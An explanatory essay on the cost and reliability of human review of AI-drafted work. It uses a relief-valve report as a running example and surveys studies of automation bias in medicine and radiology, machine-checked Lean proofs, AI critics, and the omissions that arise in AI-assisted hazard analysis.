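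In one worked example, the AI gets 65 percent of tasks right and the worker gets 75 percent right, so delegating without checking makes the work worse. In this example, delegation gives better results than manual work once the worker detects more than about 38 percent of the AI's errors. But the difference between success and failure is worth 14 units to the worker and 26 to the employer, and the employer takes only 30 percent of the worker's effort into account. The employer therefore wants more checking than the worker has reason to do.

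In the model, a worker does best by delegating either every task or none, unless the options are exactly tied. A slight improvement in the AI can therefore make someone switch from working by hand to delegating everything, or from checking the output to not checking it. Workers who are good at checking tend to produce better work with AI. Others delegate too much and produce worse work, even though they are acting rationally and have no automation bias.

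What an employer should do depends on why reviewers check too little. Telling them the true error rate should help if they overrate the drafts, as in Lijo's account of over-trust. It won't help if they check too little because they don't bear the consequences of missed errors, and the employer then has to change what they stand to gain or lose. Huang and colleagues warn that changing incentives can lower the quality of the work as well as raise it.

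### Where the search model breaks down

Lijo's model assumes that each draft has at most one consequential error, that corrected drafts are sound, that reviewers never mistake something right for an error, and that they check for a set time even after they find an error. If they stop at the first error instead, the escape rate is no longer quite constant. In one of Lijo's examples, it is 0.60 percent when 30 percent of drafts are faulty and 0.84 percent when 2 percent are, so slightly more errors get through with the better language model.

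The simple relation between error rate and checking time disappeared when Lijo tried two other detection curves. Even so, over-trust did not lead to slower or more accurate work in any of the 12 comparisons, and Lijo proves that it cannot with any possible curve.

The exponential curve doesn't fit reviewers who have a finite list of things to check. An engineer who compares 40 input values with their data sheets will have caught almost every wrong value by the end of the list. Other errors will be missed however long the reviewer checks. If the engineer doesn't know that the plant has issued a new data sheet, the old flow rate will look correct every time they compare it with the old sheet. The formula assumes that reviewers miss errors only because they haven't looked in the right place, but a reviewer can also look at an error and accept it.

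### Doctors and wrong advice

Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes a 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues in which 20 primary-care doctors edited 18 AI-drafted replies to patients. Four of the drafts contained a serious error. One misspelt the name of a medicine, one gave outdated advice on Covid vaccination, one missed the signs of a possible blood clot, and one treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

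No more than seven of the 20 doctors caught any one of the four errors, a detection rate of at most 35 percent, which is less than half of what the running example assumes. Only one doctor corrected all four, and between seven and nine sent each faulty reply unedited. Even so, 90 percent of the doctors said they trusted the AI's performance and 75 percent thought the drafts were safe.

The doctors didn't write any replies from scratch, so the simulation can't show how many would have missed the blood clot without a draft. They may also have taken less care than they would with real patients. Still, the results suggest that a qualified reader can miss a dangerous mistake in a short text.

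A randomised trial summarised by NEJM Clinician isolated the effect of wrong advice more cleanly. The 44 doctors, who had all completed a 20-hour course in using AI, worked through six invented cases and could consult GPT-4o. One group was shown error-free suggestions, and the other was shown suggestions with serious errors deliberately inserted. Despite their training, the doctors given the flawed suggestions scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning.

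Only about 70 percent of the doctors consulted the model, so its errors probably did more harm to those who read them than the group average shows. But the comparison group had correct advice, which may have raised its scores. The gap between the groups therefore combines the harm from bad advice with any benefit from good advice. A firm comparing work from model drafts with unaided work needs to know the two separately.

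In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 doctors in dermatology 16 multiple-choice questions each. The doctors first answered alone. They then saw a model's answer with its sources, judged whether each source supported it, and could change their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent, as they corrected 110 wrong answers but replaced 23 right ones with wrong ones.

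In 48 cases the doctor had been right and the model was wrong. What happened next depended heavily on the citations.

| Doctor right at first, model wrong | Kept the right answer | Gave it up |
|---|---|---|
| Saw no source that supported the model | 23 | 2 |
| Saw at least one source that seemed to support it | 8 | 15 |

Trusting an answer that a source seems to support is usually sensible. The model was right 92.9 percent of the time on questions where most of the doctors saw a supporting source, compared with 65.8 percent on the others. But when a source seemed to support a wrong answer, about two thirds of the doctors who had been right gave up their correct answer. They had looked at the evidence, so searching longer might not have prevented the mistake. The numbers are small, and Chanda and colleagues did not assign the apparent support at random, so some doctors may have been more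 inclined to see support in a source because the answer had already convinced them.

These doctors had also committed to an answer before seeing the model's, an advantage that reviewers of drafts usually lack. An engineer who opens a finished relief-valve report, for example, has no flow rate of their own to compare with the report's.

In the pathology experiment from *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), AI advice did slightly more harm than good on one measure. Experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in a sample and whether it was above or below 25 percent. In 560 assessments with AI advice, they changed their above-or-below answer to agree with the AI 67 times. The change was right in 29 cases and wrong in 38.

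The paper reports this as an automation bias rate of about 7 percent (38 of 560). That rate cannot be compared directly with the much higher dermatology rate because the two have different denominators. In the dermatology study, doctors gave up their own answer for the model's wrong one in 17 cases, which is 35 percent of the 48 cases where this could happen but only about 2 percent of all 736 decisions. A firm that reads about automation bias rates should check whether they include cases where the advice was right.

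The pathologists didn't make these harmful switches more often under time pressure, but the switches they did make left their estimates further from the truth. Longer-lasting pressure may have a wider effect. Naito (2026) reports in *Flow-by-Flow* that patent examiners get fewer hours per application when they are promoted. They then search less and grant more patents, and those patents are less likely to be valid.

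Some evidence from real clinics is also reassuring. The randomised trial in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared notes written by specialists with and without a chatbot's help. A classifier could hardly tell the two sets apart, and diagnoses, tests and treatment plans did not differ significantly. Wholesale copying from the chatbot would probably have made the notes easier to tell apart. The trial doesn't show how many of the chatbot's errors the doctors caught, because a doctor can repeat a mistake in their own words.

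### Radiologists and drafted reports

Experience helps people resist wrong suggestions, but only up to a point. The 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms. The radiologists believed a new AI product was suggesting a rating for each one, but the researchers had made up the suggestions. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

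| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Extensive | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the suggestions were wrong, the most experienced radiologists read mammograms correctly more than twice as often as the least experienced, but they still got more than half of them wrong. The exact figures don't carry over to ordinary practice, since few hospitals would keep a tool that made no errors at first and was then wrong 30 percent of the time.

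Drafted reports have done better in daily use. *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting* (Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues, 2025), a Northwestern study, compared 11,980 X-rays that radiologists reported using a model's drafts to the same number reported before they began using the model. The average time per report fell from 189 to 160 seconds, or 15.5 percent. Times didn't change for radiologists who never used the model, which makes it less likely that something else sped up the work.

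Other radiologists then reviewed 800 of the reports without knowing which had started as drafts, and found no significant difference in clinical accuracy. That is good evidence against a large drop in quality, but it can't rule out a small rise in serious errors. If each group made up half of the 800 reports and drafting raised the rate of serious errors from 1 to 2 percent, we would expect about eight in the reports that started as drafts and four in the others, a difference that could easily arise by chance.

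The results may have been better with radiologists than in the experiments with doctors because radiologists have the X-ray in front of them and have to read it anyway, so the draft mainly saves dictation. They also changed a lot of the text. The edits amounted to 31 percent of the draft's word count for the median chest X-ray and 63 percent for other X-rays, though some of this was surely style. An engineer who checked a relief-valve report by redoing the calculation would be in a similar position and would also save little time.

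Drafting may save more time on longer reports. In Northwestern's later study of 52,230 CT scans, reporting became nearly a quarter more efficient, according to Carey's *Generative AI-assisted CT reads cut reporting time*.

### The ship's cargo

People who receive a finished report often can't see the evidence behind it, and a false report can spread far before anyone checks it. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, CNN, September 2026) describes a case from spring 2026, during the war with Iran. A US special operations analyst asked a chatbot about intelligence on the manifest of a Chinese ship in the Middle East. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepts and wrongly identified the cargo as components for a nuclear weapons programme.

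The analyst then used AI again to turn the findings into a standard intelligence report and sent it out. The military planned to intercept the ship. Aircraft were in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board when officials examined the report more closely and found the mistake. One source told CNN that the report was "entirely false" and had "almost started a war".

The account relies on four anonymous sources, and neither the Pentagon nor the command responded to CNN. Nobody has said publicly what the analyst checked before sending the report, so it isn't clear whether a review failed or never happened. The second use of AI made the error harder to spot because it put a chatbot's guess into a format that officers were used to trusting. If the boarding had gone ahead, the harm would have outweighed any plausible saving in analysts' time. Lillis and Cohen also report that some older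 officials think AI adds to the pressure on analysts to produce intelligence faster.

### Rare errors

As models improve, reviewers will see fewer errors, which may make them worse at spotting those that remain. Lijo cites a 2005 paper in *Nature* by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, which found that people searching images often miss items that rarely appear. Naito applies the idea to AI output, arguing that reviewers check less when errors are rare and miss a disproportionate share of them. Searching an image is quite different from checking a calculation, so the size of the effect in reviews of technical reports is unknown. Rarity also can't fully explain missed errors, since four of the 18 drafts in the patient-message simulation were faulty.

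A lower detection rate doesn't necessarily cancel out the benefit of better drafts. If a new model cuts the share of faulty relief-valve drafts from 20 to 5 percent, the engineers would miss more errors than before only if their detection rate fell from 80 percent to below 20 percent.

The more likely mistake is to keep using the old detection rate. At 80 percent, the firm would expect 1 percent of reports to contain an error that engineers missed. If engineers who rarely see a faulty draft now find only half of the errors, the true figure is 2.5 percent. The firm wouldn't notice the difference because, as Naito points out, institutions respond to the errors they observe. An engineer who hasn't found an error for two months can't tell whether the drafts have been good or their attention has slipped.

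### An experiment on AI reviewers

Lijo tested the over-trust idea on an AI reviewer, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5. Lijo could control factors that are hard to control with human reviewers, such as the exact error rate and what the reviewer believed about it, but the results are not direct evidence about people.

The drafts were one-page briefs giving the revenue, net income and operating margin of three companies. Each was either correct or contained one deliberately inserted wrong figure. The reviewer could look up lines in the companies' financial statements, and nine lookups were enough to check a whole brief. Under its instructions, each lookup counted as three minutes lost and each missed error as ten hours lost, so a full check was worthwhile if more than 4.5 percent of drafts were faulty.

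When Lijo fixed the number of lookups, the reviewer caught 32 percent of the errors with one lookup, 48 percent with three and all of them with nine. This fits the assumption that checking yields less as it goes on. When the reviewer knew the true error rate and could choose how much to check, it checked more as the rate rose. Lijo's model predicts a gradual increase, but in 96 percent of reviews the reviewer looked up either nothing or everything.

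Lijo then put errors in 30 percent of the drafts and told the reviewer that the rate was 3 percent. The reviewer looked up nothing in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5 percent of the finished briefs contained a wrong figure. When it knew the true rate, it let no errors through. Trusting the drafts too much saved about 21 minutes of checking per brief but caused harm equivalent to 135 minutes per brief, using the values given in the instructions.

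Warning the AI reviewer to treat the claimed error rate as unverified made little difference. In 26 of 40 reviews, it noted that the rate was unverified but checked nothing. It corrected the wrong figure whenever it looked up a line that exposed it, so it missed errors only by not looking. Many of the dermatologists, however, looked at the sources and still accepted the wrong answer. Making people check for longer may therefore help less than it helped the AI reviewer.

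### Whether seeded errors are too easy to find

Most of these detection rates come from errors that researchers planted, which may be easier to find than the ones models make. In Lijo's experiment, some planted errors replaced one company's figure with another's, so the same number appeared twice in the brief. The reviewer caught 89 percent of these when it made at least one lookup, and between 44 and 67 percent of the other kinds. Lijo planned to compare planted errors with natural ones, but the drafting model made no errors of its own in 140 briefs.

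Reviewers who know that someone may have planted errors also tend to look harder than usual. Planting many errors makes errors less rare, which could raise the detection rate further. Other factors can lower it, such as the lack of real patients in a simulation or unusually subtle planted errors. If the errors in the patient messages were easier to spot than natural ones, doctors' true detection rate could be even lower than 35 percent, but greater care with real patients might raise it.

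The relief-valve firm can reduce the problem by planting errors that appeared in earlier drafts, such as a flow rate from a superseded data sheet. It can also check the result against a blind audit. Suppose reviewers corrected 32 natural consequential errors in 200 reports and auditors then found eight more. The reviewers' detection rate for natural errors is at most 32 ÷ 40, or 80 percent, because the auditors will have missed some too. If the auditors found only 40 percent of the errors left in the reports, the reviewers missed 20, and their true detection rate is 32 ÷ 52, or about 62 percent.

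A difference of this size would change the firm's decision in many cases. If its engineers find 60 percent of the errors instead of 80, and its other figures stay the same, the break-even loss from an error falls from 168 hours to about 57.

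## Making drafts quicker to check

The relief-valve firm could get better drafts or make the errors in its present drafts easier to find. In Lijo's search model, better drafts save time, but reviewers miss about as many errors as before. When errors are quicker to find, more of them are worth looking for, so reviewers miss fewer and usually finish sooner too.

In the running example, an engineer needs 47 minutes on average to find an error, and a missed error loses the firm just over 20 hours. Suppose the firm could halve either the share of faulty drafts, from 20 to 10 percent, or the search time.

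| | Now | Half as many faulty drafts | Half the search time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best checking time | 75 minutes | 43 minutes | 54 minutes |
| Total expert time per report | 98 minutes | 61 minutes | 78 minutes |
| Reports with an escaped error | 4% | 4% | 2% |
| Expert time plus harm, per report | 147 minutes | 109 minutes | 102 minutes |

The better model saves the engineers more time, but easier checking is slightly better overall once the harm from missed errors is counted. Easier checking does not always save time. If only 5 percent of drafts are faulty, halving the search time raises the best checking time from 10 to 21 minutes, because errors that took too long to look for are now worth finding. With these figures, checking gets shorter only if more than 8 percent of drafts are faulty. A firm that kept checking for 75 minutes would raise its detection rate from 80 to 96 percent.

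### Do people check more when it is easier?

Older experiments on people support part of this prediction. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, gave 731 online participants mazes with four possible exits. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80 percent of the time. Some participants saw only the suggestion, while others also saw the suggested path highlighted on the maze. When the suggestion was wrong, that path ran through a wall.

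The highlighting did not change how often people accepted a wrong exit on small and medium mazes. It reduced wrong acceptances on the largest mazes, because following a coloured line is far less work than solving a 50-by-50 maze. Explanations that were easier to follow reduced wrong acceptances more. In another experiment, participants accepted fewer wrong suggestions when a correct answer earned them more money. So people checked more when checking was easier or when a correct answer paid more, which matches the assumption in the search model.

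Errors in professional drafts are seldom as obvious as a path through a maze wall. In several earlier studies that Vasconcelos and colleagues review, explanations made people agree with the AI more often whether it was right or wrong. The maze results suggest that people skipped checking those explanations because it took about as much effort as doing the task. Having an explanation may also have reassured them.

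In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) gave people an AI assistant to help them fact-check a model's statements. The assistant improved accuracy, but people relied on it too much when it displayed its verdict, confidence and an explanation. Showing only search results and evidence led to more appropriate trust.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested showing people the model's two best candidate answers on 122 questions where the model had low confidence. This raised people's accuracy by 17.4 percentage points on questions the model had got right. The gain on questions it had got wrong was 5.3 points, which could have been due to chance.

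For the relief-valve firm, this suggests that the data sheet row a flow rate came from is more useful than a paragraph on why the model chose it.

### Source links and marked changes

Source links let the reviewer go straight from a claim to the exact passage behind it. An engineer can compare two numbers in seconds if the link goes to the right row of a table, but saves little time if it goes to a 90-page manual. Reviewers can use these links to find miscopied values and claims that no source supports. Ordinary software can also confirm that a quoted passage appears in the document, which catches invented quotations before anyone reads the draft.

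The reviewer still has to judge whether the passage supports the claim. The dermatologists described earlier often gave up a correct answer when a source seemed to back the model's wrong one. A link also doesn't show that the source is the right one. If the draft takes its flow rate from a superseded data sheet, an engineer who follows the link will see that the numbers match and move on with more confidence than before. The firm could reduce this risk by having the software display each document's revision and warn when a newer one exists.

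Marked changes are useful when a draft starts from an approved document, such as last year's report on the same vessel. The engineer sees each insertion and deletion and can quickly spot a set pressure that changed for no reason. But the marks draw attention away from unchanged text, where an outdated flow rate would be. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, describes a comparable situation in software. Even when a reviewer looks at a compact list of changes and all the tests have passed, the record may not show whether the reviewer saw the riskiest decisions.

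### Recalculation, fixed fields and tests

A program can rerun the draft's calculation from its stated inputs and show the two results side by side. This catches arithmetic and unit conversion errors, so the engineer doesn't have to check for them with a calculator. It does not catch a wrong input, because the program will size the valve for whatever flow the draft states. It also misses a wrong formula if the model wrote both the report and the program, so the firm should use a calculation that its engineers have already validated.

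Fixed fields keep some errors out of the draft. Microsoft's *Separating Deterministic Extraction from AI Inference in Industrial Summarization* (2026) describes a prototype that summarised industrial shift logs for the next crew. At first a model wrote the whole summary in a machine-readable format. Every output was in the correct format, but each had at least one required section missing or empty.

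The developers then found that the log already contained the values for more than half of the fields. Ordinary software now copies those values, including times, severity levels and the operator's descriptions, and the model handles only what needs interpretation, such as classifying a condition. If the model returns a different value for a copied field, the software keeps the original and records the discrepancy.

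In a test on 15 synthetic logs, this raised the share of complete summaries from zero to 47 percent. The share reached 100 percent after the developers made the software write an entry wherever it had searched and found nothing. A summary counted as complete if its sections were filled, so the model could still have classified a condition wrongly. Microsoft had not tested the system on real logs, and subject experts had not checked which fields needed interpretation.

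A relief-valve report would suit this approach. Software could copy the fluid, temperature, set pressure and flow rate from the plant's database, and the engineer could spend the time saved checking whether the report covers the right emergencies. The software would also copy any errors in the database, though, and a neat form might make the wrong values look more reliable.

Automated tests compare what a program does with what it should do, so the reviewer can start with the tests that failed. The firm could run its sizing program on vessels whose correct valve sizes it already knows, and test that a higher flow never leads to a smaller valve. Reviewers of AI-written code seem to value this kind of evidence. In the survey behind *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), they said they relied less on trust and explanations for such code, and more on concrete validation.

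Work that passes a test can still have faults the test doesn't cover. In METR's study, software maintainers would have rejected about half of the code that passed the automated tests. Jarmak distinguishes checks that may not have run properly on the version under review from checks that may be unable to tell good work from bad. A report that shows a test as passed should therefore also record which version the test ran on.

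### Machine-checked proofs

Liang (2026) argues in *The Novelty Bottleneck* that the effort of checking normally grows roughly in proportion to the amount of work. Tests and formal proofs can prevent this, because a machine can inspect every line. People still have to specify what they want, and in Liang's model that effort keeps growing with the number of new decisions in a task.

The clearest case is mathematics, where a computer can check theorems and proofs written in Lean, a language introduced in 2013. A small part of the program, the kernel, verifies that each step follows from definitions, axioms and earlier results. According to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026), this reduces the need for repeated manual checking. A reviewer who trusts the check can skip the proof, however long, and read only what it claims to prove.

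About 45 percent of the 722 mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October 2026 came with Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). The three papers that OpenAI withdrew the next day had none. Retraction Watch reports that a single sign error broke both the argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on. Lean's kernel would have rejected a step with the wrong sign. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer write in *On mass-produced math* (2026) that 14 other proofs needed repairs within days of the release, which they consider normal at the frontier of mathematics.

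#### What people still have to check

The most important remaining check is whether the formal statement means the same as the one in the paper. Xena gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, with n at least 3, aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ. This is false in Lean, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

People would notice that mistake because nobody could prove the statement. A mistake that makes a theorem too easy to prove is more dangerous. If someone accidentally adds a condition that no number can satisfy, Lean will accept a proof of the theorem even though it applies to no numbers.

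The formal statement can also correctly express a less ambitious result than the paper's. Xena reports that for around 38 of 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI presented one paper as a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper and does not establish the conjecture. OpenAI had never said that the code covered the main theorems, but a reader who saw only that the paper "comes with Lean code" could easily have assumed that it did.

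A Lean expert can usually compare the two statements quickly, but some comparisons require a lot of reading. The company Axiom has formalised the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose original proof fills tens of thousands of pages. The meaning of the formal statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Xena had not met anyone who had carefully checked all the definitions that matter, and considers the working proof the best evidence that they are right. That is reasonable evidence, because a wrong definition would probably have made the theorem impossible to prove.

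Someone also has to run the check, which can require a powerful computer. Anthropic formalised a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 13 million lines of code. Xena's author ran out of memory trying to compile it and needed a machine with 96 processor cores. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* sets out increasingly strict checks and recommends treating unreviewed AI-generated proofs as possibly malicious, meaning the code might exploit a bug or mislead the user.

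| Check | What it adds |
|---|---|
| Tick marks in the editor | Finds gaps in this proof |
| List of axioms used | Finds gaps in earlier results the proof depends on, and any extra assumptions |
| Second run through the kernel | Finds theorems that bypassed the normal check |
| Comparison with a trusted statement, in an isolated environment | Finds a proof of a different statement, and protects against harmful code |

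Even the strictest check relies on a person having written the trusted statement correctly and on Lean's kernel, which has had at least one soundness bug.

Until 2026, writing formal proofs was too slow for most drafts. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that a Meta project to formalise 26 textbooks, published in May, was full of errors. By September, Anthropic's agents had formalised Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, and in November Anthropic said the same job took 30 hours. Axiom found 96 errors in 47 published papers while formalising the classification. All were minor and correctable, but the human referees had presumably missed them.

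The same method only partly works for engineering drafts. A proof could establish that a valve size follows from a flow rate and a formula, but somebody has to look up whether the plant still uses that flow rate.

### A second model as critic

When a draft can't be checked automatically, another model can read it and list suspected errors. The reviewer sees each one next to the relevant passage and decides whether the suspicion is justified. These comments can be very useful. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed AI reviews of papers from the Nature journals. One expert credited an AI reviewer with noticing that a paper gave its numbers in the wrong order, producing a physiologically impossible value.

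In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers to test how well critics catch them. The best critic caught 71 and the worst caught 30. Together, the critics caught 93, and the seven they missed were all deletions of information. The choice of critic therefore matters, and using several helps. But Litvak did not count false alarms, so a critic could have scored well by objecting to nearly everything.

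False alarms take up the reviewer's time and may teach them to ignore the critic. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), AI reviewers received 45 copies of papers with planted errors and 15 clean copies in each of two fields, astrophysics and machine learning. The clean copies can be used to measure false alarms, but published papers contain mistakes of their own, so each complaint about a clean copy needs a separate judgement. The relief-valve firm could run the same kind of test with old reports that it has audited thoroughly.

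*One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) describes a system designed to filter out false alarms before they reach a person. One part searches a mathematical solution for errors, and another classifies each suspected error as substantial, minor or imaginary. Compared with methods based on voting, the system cut the number of invalid solutions that people had to review by 46 percent on average, while rejecting valid ones at the same low rate. Of these results, this comes closest to measuring reviewer time, though it counts reviews rather than minutes.

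The AAAI-26 conference on artificial intelligence supplied AI reviews alongside human ones, and *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports that respondents to its survey preferred the AI reviews on several criteria, including technical accuracy. Authors know their own papers well, so their opinion is some evidence of the reviews' quality, but it doesn't show how many errors the reviews missed or whether they saved the human reviewers time.

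#### When two models share an error

A critic is most useful when it catches errors that the reviewer and the drafting model would both miss. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) tested whether a different model catches such errors better than the one that wrote the draft. Claude Opus 4.6 had produced 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts, each containing five planted errors, and Song ran 900 review sessions with that model and three others.

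Two reviews by the drafting model, each in a new session, caught 42.7 percent of the errors. One such review plus one by a different model, GPT-5.4, caught 56.7 percent. However, two reviews by GPT-5.4 did not do significantly worse than the mixed pair, so the gain may have come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer. A cheaper model from another company, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored lower than the drafting model did when it reviewed its own work in the same conversation. Song could not verify the records of the drafting model's reviews, which weakens the comparison.

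Asking the same model to look again may be counterproductive. In an earlier experiment by Song, a second round of review increased false alarms by 62 percent without finding more of the errors.

Different models also make some of the same mistakes, perhaps because they are trained on much of the same text. Song cites a 2025 analysis by Kim and colleagues of more than 350 models. On one set of tests, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time. Larger and more accurate models made more similar errors, so agreement between two of the best models is weaker evidence of a correct answer than it seems.

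Models can also share an error because they were given the same outdated source. If the drafting model and the critic both receive the superseded data sheet, the critic will not flag the outdated flow rate. The firm could give the critic the plant's current list of documents, which the drafting model did not have.

The critic's value depends heavily on this overlap. Suppose that engineers still check each report for 75 minutes and spend another 15 on the critic's comments, most of which are false alarms. Over 100 reports, that adds 25 hours. The engineers would have missed four errors on their own. If the critic catches two of those, each takes about 12.5 extra hours to find, which is worthwhile when an escaped error loses the firm 20 hours. If the critic mostly repeats what the engineers already notice and catches only one, finding that error takes 25 extra hours, and the firm would do better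 without the critic. To find out which case applies, the firm has to count the errors that only the critic caught. Naito points out that delegating verification to AI creates something new to verify, and that the chain ends with a human reviewer whose time is limited.

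## Reviewing drafts that may leave something out

Source links, recalculation and marked changes help a reviewer check what a draft contains. They help much less when the worst error is an omission. Suppose a relief-valve report sizes the valve correctly for a blocked outlet but leaves out the possibility of a fire under the vessel, which would require a larger valve. Every number in the report matches its source, so the engineer will notice the fault only by thinking of the fire. AI critics also have trouble detecting omissions, as Litvak's test showed.

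Omissions are most serious in hazard analysis, the listing of ways a system could cause harm. A wrong entry wastes some time, but a missing one can leave people with no protection against a danger. *The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) explains why reviewers also have no definitive list to check a draft against. Nobody can verify that a list is complete before the system enters service, and companies tend to keep their incident records private. Experienced engineers can analyse the same system differently without any of them being wrong. The severity of a hazard also depends on the setting. An unexpected movement of a robot's arm is minor in a supervised factory cell but critical in the home of a person with dementia.

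People want models to draft hazard analyses because the work takes a lot of expert time. Fraunhofer IIS's *From “ChatGPT, list hazards” to Reliable Hazard Identification* notes that a sufficiently comprehensive list of hazards often requires expert workshops and several review cycles.

### How engineers list hazards

In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), engineers list the ways each component of a system could fail and trace the effects of each failure. They often score each failure for severity, likelihood and how hard it would be to detect. For a pressure vessel, one entry might describe a level sensor that sticks at a low reading, so that the vessel overfills.

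Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA) starts instead with how a system is controlled. Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues explain in *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) that it assumes most accidents in complex, software-heavy systems come from unsafe interactions between parts that each work as designed. Analysts name the losses they want to prevent and the hazards, or dangerous states of the whole system, that could lead to them. They then map who or what controls each part of the system and ask how each control action could be unsafe. An action might be missing when needed, harmful when taken, badly timed, or too long or too short. For example, an operator who closes the vessel's outlet while an automatic controller keeps the feed pump running could burst the vessel without any component failing.

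A plant with 30 control actions has 120 such combinations to consider, and each unsafe one can have several causes. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) treats this growth as a major obstacle to finishing the analysis and proposes using models to help with the later steps.

Software can prevent some omissions in those steps. Tetteh and colleagues' tool creates an empty slot for every combination of controller, control action and type of unsafe action. The model has to fill each slot with an unsafe action or a reason why none applies. But the model also writes the list of controllers, and nothing ensures that the list is complete. If the model leaves out the maintenance operator, the software creates no slots for the operator's actions, and the finished table still looks complete.

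### What expert-judged studies have measured

The best-known results, three of which Siddique summarises, come from old models. In 2023, Diemert and Weber used ChatGPT to support an STPA of several versions of a water heater, and 64 percent of the model's responses contained useful information. In a 2024 study by Charalampidou and colleagues, experts needed to correct about half of the unsafe control actions that ChatGPT-4 generated.

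The remaining study, *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?* (2026), tested four leading models on hazard and operability studies, in which a team applies guide words such as "more", "less" or "reverse" to the flows, pressures and temperatures in a plant. Only 19 to 37 percent of the models' scenarios were semantically valid.

Some early failures came from applying the method incorrectly. MIT PSAS's *Using ChatGPT for STPA* (2024) gave ChatGPT the official handbook and asked it for the hazards of a telecommunications satellite. None of the hazards it listed complied with the handbook. For example, it listed a malfunction of the thermal control system, which is a component failure and not a dangerous state of the whole system. Kaya, Bovell and Sujan (2025), in *Large language models powered system safety assessment*, had ChatGPT and Gemini carry out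 an STPA alone and found weaknesses in both, though ChatGPT's answers were generally more comprehensive.

Each of the three percentages gives the share of a model's output that was useful, valid or in need of correction, so none of them measures omissions, even for the models tested. To judge omissions, a reviewer needs to know the coverage, which is the share of real hazards that appear in the list. A model that lists ten valid hazards and leaves out 90 would score 100 percent for validity and 10 percent for coverage.

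Without an answer key, a firm can only estimate coverage. It could delete entries from an analysis it trusts and count how many its reviewers put back, but this tests them only on hazards that somebody has already thought of. To estimate how many hazards nobody has listed, the firm can adapt a method biologists use to count fish. Suppose two engineers work separately and list 12 and 10 ways the vessel could burst, with 8 in common. The second engineer found 8 of the first engineer's 12, or two thirds. If the second engineer also found two thirds of all the hazards, the total is 10 ÷ (2/3), or 15. The two lists together contain 14, so about one is still missing. The estimate will be too low if both engineers tend to overlook the same things, which is likely if they trained together.

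Research since then has not settled how much models leave out. *From Safety Documentation to Safety Knowledge Support* (Gangopadhyay, Adler and colleagues, 2026) reviews 90 papers published between 2023 and 2026 on language models in safety engineering. Many of the papers report that models quickly produce useful candidates but miss rare hazards and write generic or duplicate entries. Researchers often test models on small public examples, which may have been in the models' training data. Gangopadhyay and colleagues propose comparing models' output with experts' own analyses of unpublished cases, and measuring coverage and review effort, but they have not yet done this.

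Several recent studies use newer models or more careful prompts. In *From Checklists to Chatbots*, Hildebrandt and Arigi (2025) had Claude Opus 4.1 analyse how operators might err when a steam generator tube ruptures in a nuclear plant, and two experts in the analysis method reviewed the result. In *AI-assisted HAZOP*, Fulford, Wilkinson and colleagues (2025) used elaborate prompts to draft a hazard and operability study of a portable water system.

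Stronger models may leave out less. Tetteh and colleagues ran their tool on its own design and looked for 29 safety principles in the results. A pair of models that included Claude Opus 4.8 covered 26 of them, and a weaker pair covered 15. However, a program scored coverage by matching wording, and its scores agreed only modestly with an AI judge's (a kappa of 0.39).

No published study appears to have tested a current model on a hazard analysis and also timed experts doing the same analysis unaided, so nobody can say how much expert time a model saves or whether the finished hazard lists are more complete. Siddique reports that some vendors and consultants nevertheless promise to cut certification effort by 60 to 80 percent.

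### The competence shadow

A reviewer who reads a model's list may become worse at thinking of items the list omits. Siddique calls this effect the "competence shadow" and describes four ways it could arise.

A draft's categories can limit which omissions a reviewer notices. If a model groups a care robot's hazards into collisions and mechanical failures, the reviewer will easily think of more collisions, but may not think about how a confused resident would respond to a warning signal.

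Checking entries also takes up time. Reviewers can see their progress through a list, but looking for missing hazards has no obvious end. Siddique estimates that reviewers spend 60 to 70 percent of their effort checking what is there. Tetteh and colleagues' tool produced between 45 and 183 unsafe control actions per system. At two minutes per entry, an engineer would need about six hours to check the longest list before looking for anything missing.

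Reviewers who do think of a new hazard may doubt themselves because the model didn't list it, and leave it out. This resembles automation bias, except that the reviewer is relying on an omission. Finally, managers who see a model produce a draft in minutes may shorten the schedule, which leaves less time to look for omissions and makes the other effects worse.

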